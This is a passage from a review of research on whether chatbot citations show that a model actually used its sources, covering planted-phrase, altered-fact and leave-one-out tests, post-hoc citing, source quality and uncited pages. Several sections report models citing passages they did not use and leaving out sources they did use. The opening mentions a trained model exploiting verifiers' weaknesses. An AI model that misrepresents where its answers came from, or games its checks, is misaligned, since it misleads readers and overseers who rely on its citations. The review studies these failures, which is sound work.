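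Separate verifiers can share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as GPT-OSS-120B, but that the two had a nearly identical mix of mistakes. Both could therefore wrongly accept answers from a model that has learned to exploit partial support. Human labels on a fresh sample of the trained model's answers would be a better check, and a few hundred would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the ones in these experiments.

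## Whether the model used the source, and whether the source is reliable

The tests described so far compare a claim with a source, or a model's citation with the one an author chose. They don't show whether the model took the claim from the source it cites, since the sentence and its citation would look the same either way. They also don't show whether the source is reliable.

### Answering first and citing afterwards

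A chatbot can write a sentence from memory and only then look for a source that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

Causal influence is hard to observe, so the researchers tested whether citations stay the same when irrelevant text is added to the documents and the answer doesn't change, as they should if citations reflect that influence. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere that was specially trained to cite documents. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question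 again.

The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When it did, Command R+ cited the altered passage for the phrase 12% of the time (116 of 936) if the passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else.

The abstract's claim that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness overstates this result. The 57% measures how often planting a phrase in a passage led the model to cite that passage, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The planted phrase may also fit a relevant passage. If a passage describes the tallest penguin without naming it, adding "Emperor penguin" could make the passage look like real support. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so some of the new citations may have been added alongside the original one instead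 of replacing it.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage is cited only if it replaces the original source. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Heath Ledger. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. The citation switched to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, but for only 2.9% on a set based on web text.

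The reproduction also adds a control, which counts how often the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the planted version scores 79% to 90%, which looks alarming, but the control scores 100% by construction. (Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% should not have this problem.)

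Even the lower rates can be explained without assuming that the model answered from memory. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage contained the words of the claim. The model may have matched words carelessly, which is also a fault, but a different one from answering from memory.

### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct test changes the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had six open models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) answer questions from five passages. They then picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that follows the passages will now report the false number instead of repeating the original from memory. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B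 still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

In the cases that the researchers could classify, the models kept the original number between 1.2% of the time (the smallest model) and 15.7% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B). In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for other answers, so a missing citation doesn't indicate where an answer came from.

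The rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved a date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B keeps the original | Qwen2.5-14B keeps the original |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

So the test partly measures how readily a model accepts implausible claims. A model that rejects an absurd date is being sensible, but it shouldn't then cite the passage that contains it. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B did better than either expected outcome by reporting the false number and warning that the source seemed to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as following the passages. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

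Small leaks also affect the results. The first version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Changing the titles as well, and discarding cases where the question contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Neither outcome proves whether the model used the passages when they were still accurate. It may have taken the date from a passage the first time and answered from memory only when the passage became implausible. Or it may have answered from memory the first time and followed the passages only when they disagreed. A model can also know an answer without using it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

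Abbas and colleagues also tested whether a verifier can detect answers from memory, and found that small entailment models did no better than chance. They attribute this to a structural limit, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in this experiment the cited passages did not agree with the answers from memory, since the researchers had removed the original number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claim's number in none of the 35 answers from memory and in 96.5% of the others. A program that only searched the passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result therefore shows that these verifiers were bad at noticing changed numbers.

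### Removing a source that has a twin

Other tests delete a source. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the simplest version, called leave-one-out. If R is the response, Q the question, C all the sources and sᵢ one of them, the score of that source is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

A high score means the response becomes much less likely without the source. This is what Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution.

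The test can fail when two sources contain the same information. Suppose a chatbot has both the trial report on pelorin, the invented migraine drug, and a review that repeats its main result. The probability of the correct answer is 0.90 with both sources, 0.88 if either one is removed, and 0.20 if both are removed. Each source alone therefore scores only 0.02 (using natural logarithms), while the pair scores 1.50. Someone who looked only at the individual scores would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had not used its sources.

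Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents with charts and tables. One report, for example, states that 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than usual in a chart, in the text beside it, and twice more on a later page. The researchers first masked only the place that a benchmark lists as the evidence, then every place where they had found the fact. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions whose evidence was repeated in this way. It still answered 30 correctly after the first step but only 17 after the second. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second.

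These questions were selected, and the input always included a copy, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions. In a separate sample from the same benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy outside the listed evidence. Copies were much more common in financial reports, which often repeat a figure in several statements.

Covering every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. Adjusting the scores doesn't solve this. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives a source credit only for what the remaining text can't supply, so two identical sources would each get little. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) divides each positive leave-one-out score by the total of those scores and treats a source as used if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of sources.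 Both identical sources would then count as used. But the largest of k shares is always at least 1/k, so even if the model answered entirely from memory, one tiny positive score that arose by accident would make the method label at least one source as used.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue that researchers have to look inside a model to tell whether it used a source, because inputs and outputs alone can't show this. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited the document. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and the model's representation of the answer was not among the main factors.

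This suggests the model may decide what to answer and what to cite by partly separate processes, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much these processes overlap. Their irrelevant documents were about other subjects, which made matching names a good strategy. Documents that mention Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test.

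### Citing while writing or afterwards

Some systems add citations only after they have written an answer. Wallat and colleagues consider this unfaithful by design if the system runs a new search for supporting sources, because those sources played no part in writing the answer. This approach may still produce better support.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human judges found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers when citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when the model cited as it wrote. On ALCE, the most developed method for citing afterwards had 75% coverage and 42% citation correctness, against 37% and 21% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, a set of short claims to verify, citing while writing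 was more often correct (94% against 75%) but had much lower coverage (27% against 74%).

The definitions make the FEVER figures puzzling. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the share of correct citations that appear in the response, which is nearly their definition of recall, and correctness as citation F1. If recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%, even with perfect precision. Coverage and recall must therefore measure different things in practice, so it isn't clear how the higher coverage helps a reader.

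The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citation timing either. The advanced method for citing afterwards searches and verifies in several rounds, while its counterpart uses step-by-step reasoning. The extra checking could explain why citing afterwards does better on ALCE. None of the measures test whether the model used the source, so a system could score well on all of them while writing every answer from memory.

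### Right answers with incomplete citations

A model that depends on its sources may still not cite all of them. Buchmann and Gurevych built the CiteControl benchmark to measure missing citations separately from wrong answers. Each question comes with about 20 documents and a list of those that contain the evidence. The table shows how much of that evidence the models cited on questions they answered correctly.

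| Model | One document needed (SQuAD) | Two to four needed (MuSiQue) | Synthetic news (NeoQA) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4% | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 54.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 73.8% | 74.6% |

The models usually cited the document that contained the words of the answer. They were more likely to leave out documents needed for earlier steps, such as the one that identifies the capital in the Kinshasa coup example.

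Memory could explain some of the gaps on MuSiQue, which uses Wikipedia, because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the document. Memory can't easily explain the gaps on NeoQA, whose news articles are artificial, so Qwen3-32B probably used documents there that it didn't cite. Citations can therefore name sources that had no influence and omit sources that did.

### A faithful copy of a bad page

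In one of the altered cases in *Cited but Unused*, the passages gave 1967 as the release year of the first iPhone. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. A verifier should accept this claim because the model used its sources and they support it, even though the date is 40 years too early.

The researchers planted that error, but the web has plenty of its own. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, scored the pages themselves. They put 100 questions to 12 systems, including chatbots, Google and three search tools made for AI, and collected 3,996 sources. Each page got a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures:

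- **Content:** relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality.
- **The page and its publisher:** freshness, accountability of the owner, accountability of the author, reputation of the site and clarity of layout.

The overall score gives each content measure one and a half times the weight of the others and has a maximum of 100.

| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site reputation | Overall |
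|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 leads because it cites accountable, neutral pages, even though these pages are slightly less relevant than Google's top five results. The systems ranked fourth to twelfth are within about three points of each other (0.16 on the five-point scale), so their order means little. One of the researchers also works for Gensee, which came third.

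A language model did the scoring. Jin and colleagues' table lists its average errors against human graders as 0.54 points for owner accountability, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness, although their text says it stayed within 0.5 points on every measure. The test used only 45 pages, and the examples in the model's instructions came from those same pages, so errors on new pages could be larger.

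The "factual accuracy" score also mainly measures how well a page supports its claims. A page earns a 5 if it backs its claims with primary sources, and a 3 if the claims are plausible but have no evidence. This is a reasonable way to judge thousands of pages, though it can underrate a page that is correct but has no references. A high score makes a source more likely to be reliable, but it doesn't confirm any particular sentence, since even a well-referenced article can misreport a trial.

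Another possible warning sign is a citation to an AI-generated page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audits the answers of four AI search engines to 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and finds citations to pages that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. If a chatbot wrote a page, citing it may add no independent evidence, though the page isn't necessarily false and detection tools make mistakes.

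### Pages read but not cited

Judging only the cited pages leaves out pages that a system read but didn't cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted these uncited pages for 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 by subtracting the number of pages each answer cited from the number in the system's search log.

| Model family | Median pages in log | Median pages cited | Median gap | Answers with no citation |
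|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 4 | 92% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11% |

The zero for GPT-4o probably reflects what OpenAI logs, not better practice. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI lists little beyond the pages the answer cites, and 7% of GPT-4o's citations didn't appear in the log at all. A company can therefore improve this score by disclosing less.

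The researchers call the gap "exploitation", assuming that every page in a log was relevant and that the model used it. But a system may open ten pages, six of which repeat the other four, and reasonably cite only four. To show that an uncited page influenced the answer, someone would have to remove or change that page, which raises the difficulties described above. The study also didn't test whether the citations were accurate.

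For readers, the content of uncited pages matters more than their number. Suppose a system finds ten trials of pelorin, three of which show a benefit, and cites only those three in its report. Every sentence could be fully supported by a reliable source that the model used, and the report would still mislead readers because it leaves out the other seven trials.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes an audit method that estimates which way all the available documents point on average, correcting for how likely the system was to select each one. On questions from medical systematic reviews, the estimate was 9.2% closer to the true average than a plain average of the documents the system had read. On records from a public research agent, the improvement was 60.1%. The correction requires the probability of each selection, which commercial systems don't normally publish.

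### Who needs to know

A reader who only wants to check a claim can reasonably ignore how the model reached it. If the trial report gives the number of migraine days, it supports the claim whether the model read it before or after writing the claim. People also write down things they know and look up a reference afterwards. Buchmann and Gurevych take this view of citations, which they see as meant to let users verify a response quickly.

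Post-rationalisation, where a model already has an answer and then finds a page that agrees, can be slightly reassuring because the model's earlier source and the page may be separate pieces of evidence. They are not separate if the model learned the answer from the same page during training, and the citation is misleading if the model passed over other pages that disagreed.

Wallat and colleagues reply that in law and medicine, many readers can't easily judge whether a complex document supports a claim, so they rely on the citation as a sign that the model worked from it. This describes people's behavior fairly, but a better check of support would help those readers more than proof that the model used the document, because a model can use a court judgment and still misread it.

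Other purposes put the properties in a different order:

| Purpose | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Checking a single claim | Support, and a reliable source |
| Deciding what the evidence as a whole shows | Reliable sources, and what the system left out |
| Finding out why a system gave a wrong answer | Use |
| Making sure that a corrected document changes the answers | Use |
| Paying publishers for their contribution | Use, including of uncited pages |

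Whether the model used the source matters most for safety in the fourth case. Suppose a hospital gives a chatbot its dosing guidelines, and the chatbot answers from memory but cites the guidelines. Every citation passes as long as the remembered doses match the guidelines. If the hospital lowers a dose, the chatbot may keep giving the old one while citing the new page. A verifier could catch the error then, but testing the chatbot on a copy of the guidelines with a few doses changed would reveal the problem before a patient was at risk.

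Publishers can't run such tests on a company's private system. Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies release standard records of every page a system retrieves and cites. Those records would show which pages the system had read, but paying publishers based on influence would still require experiments that only the company can run.
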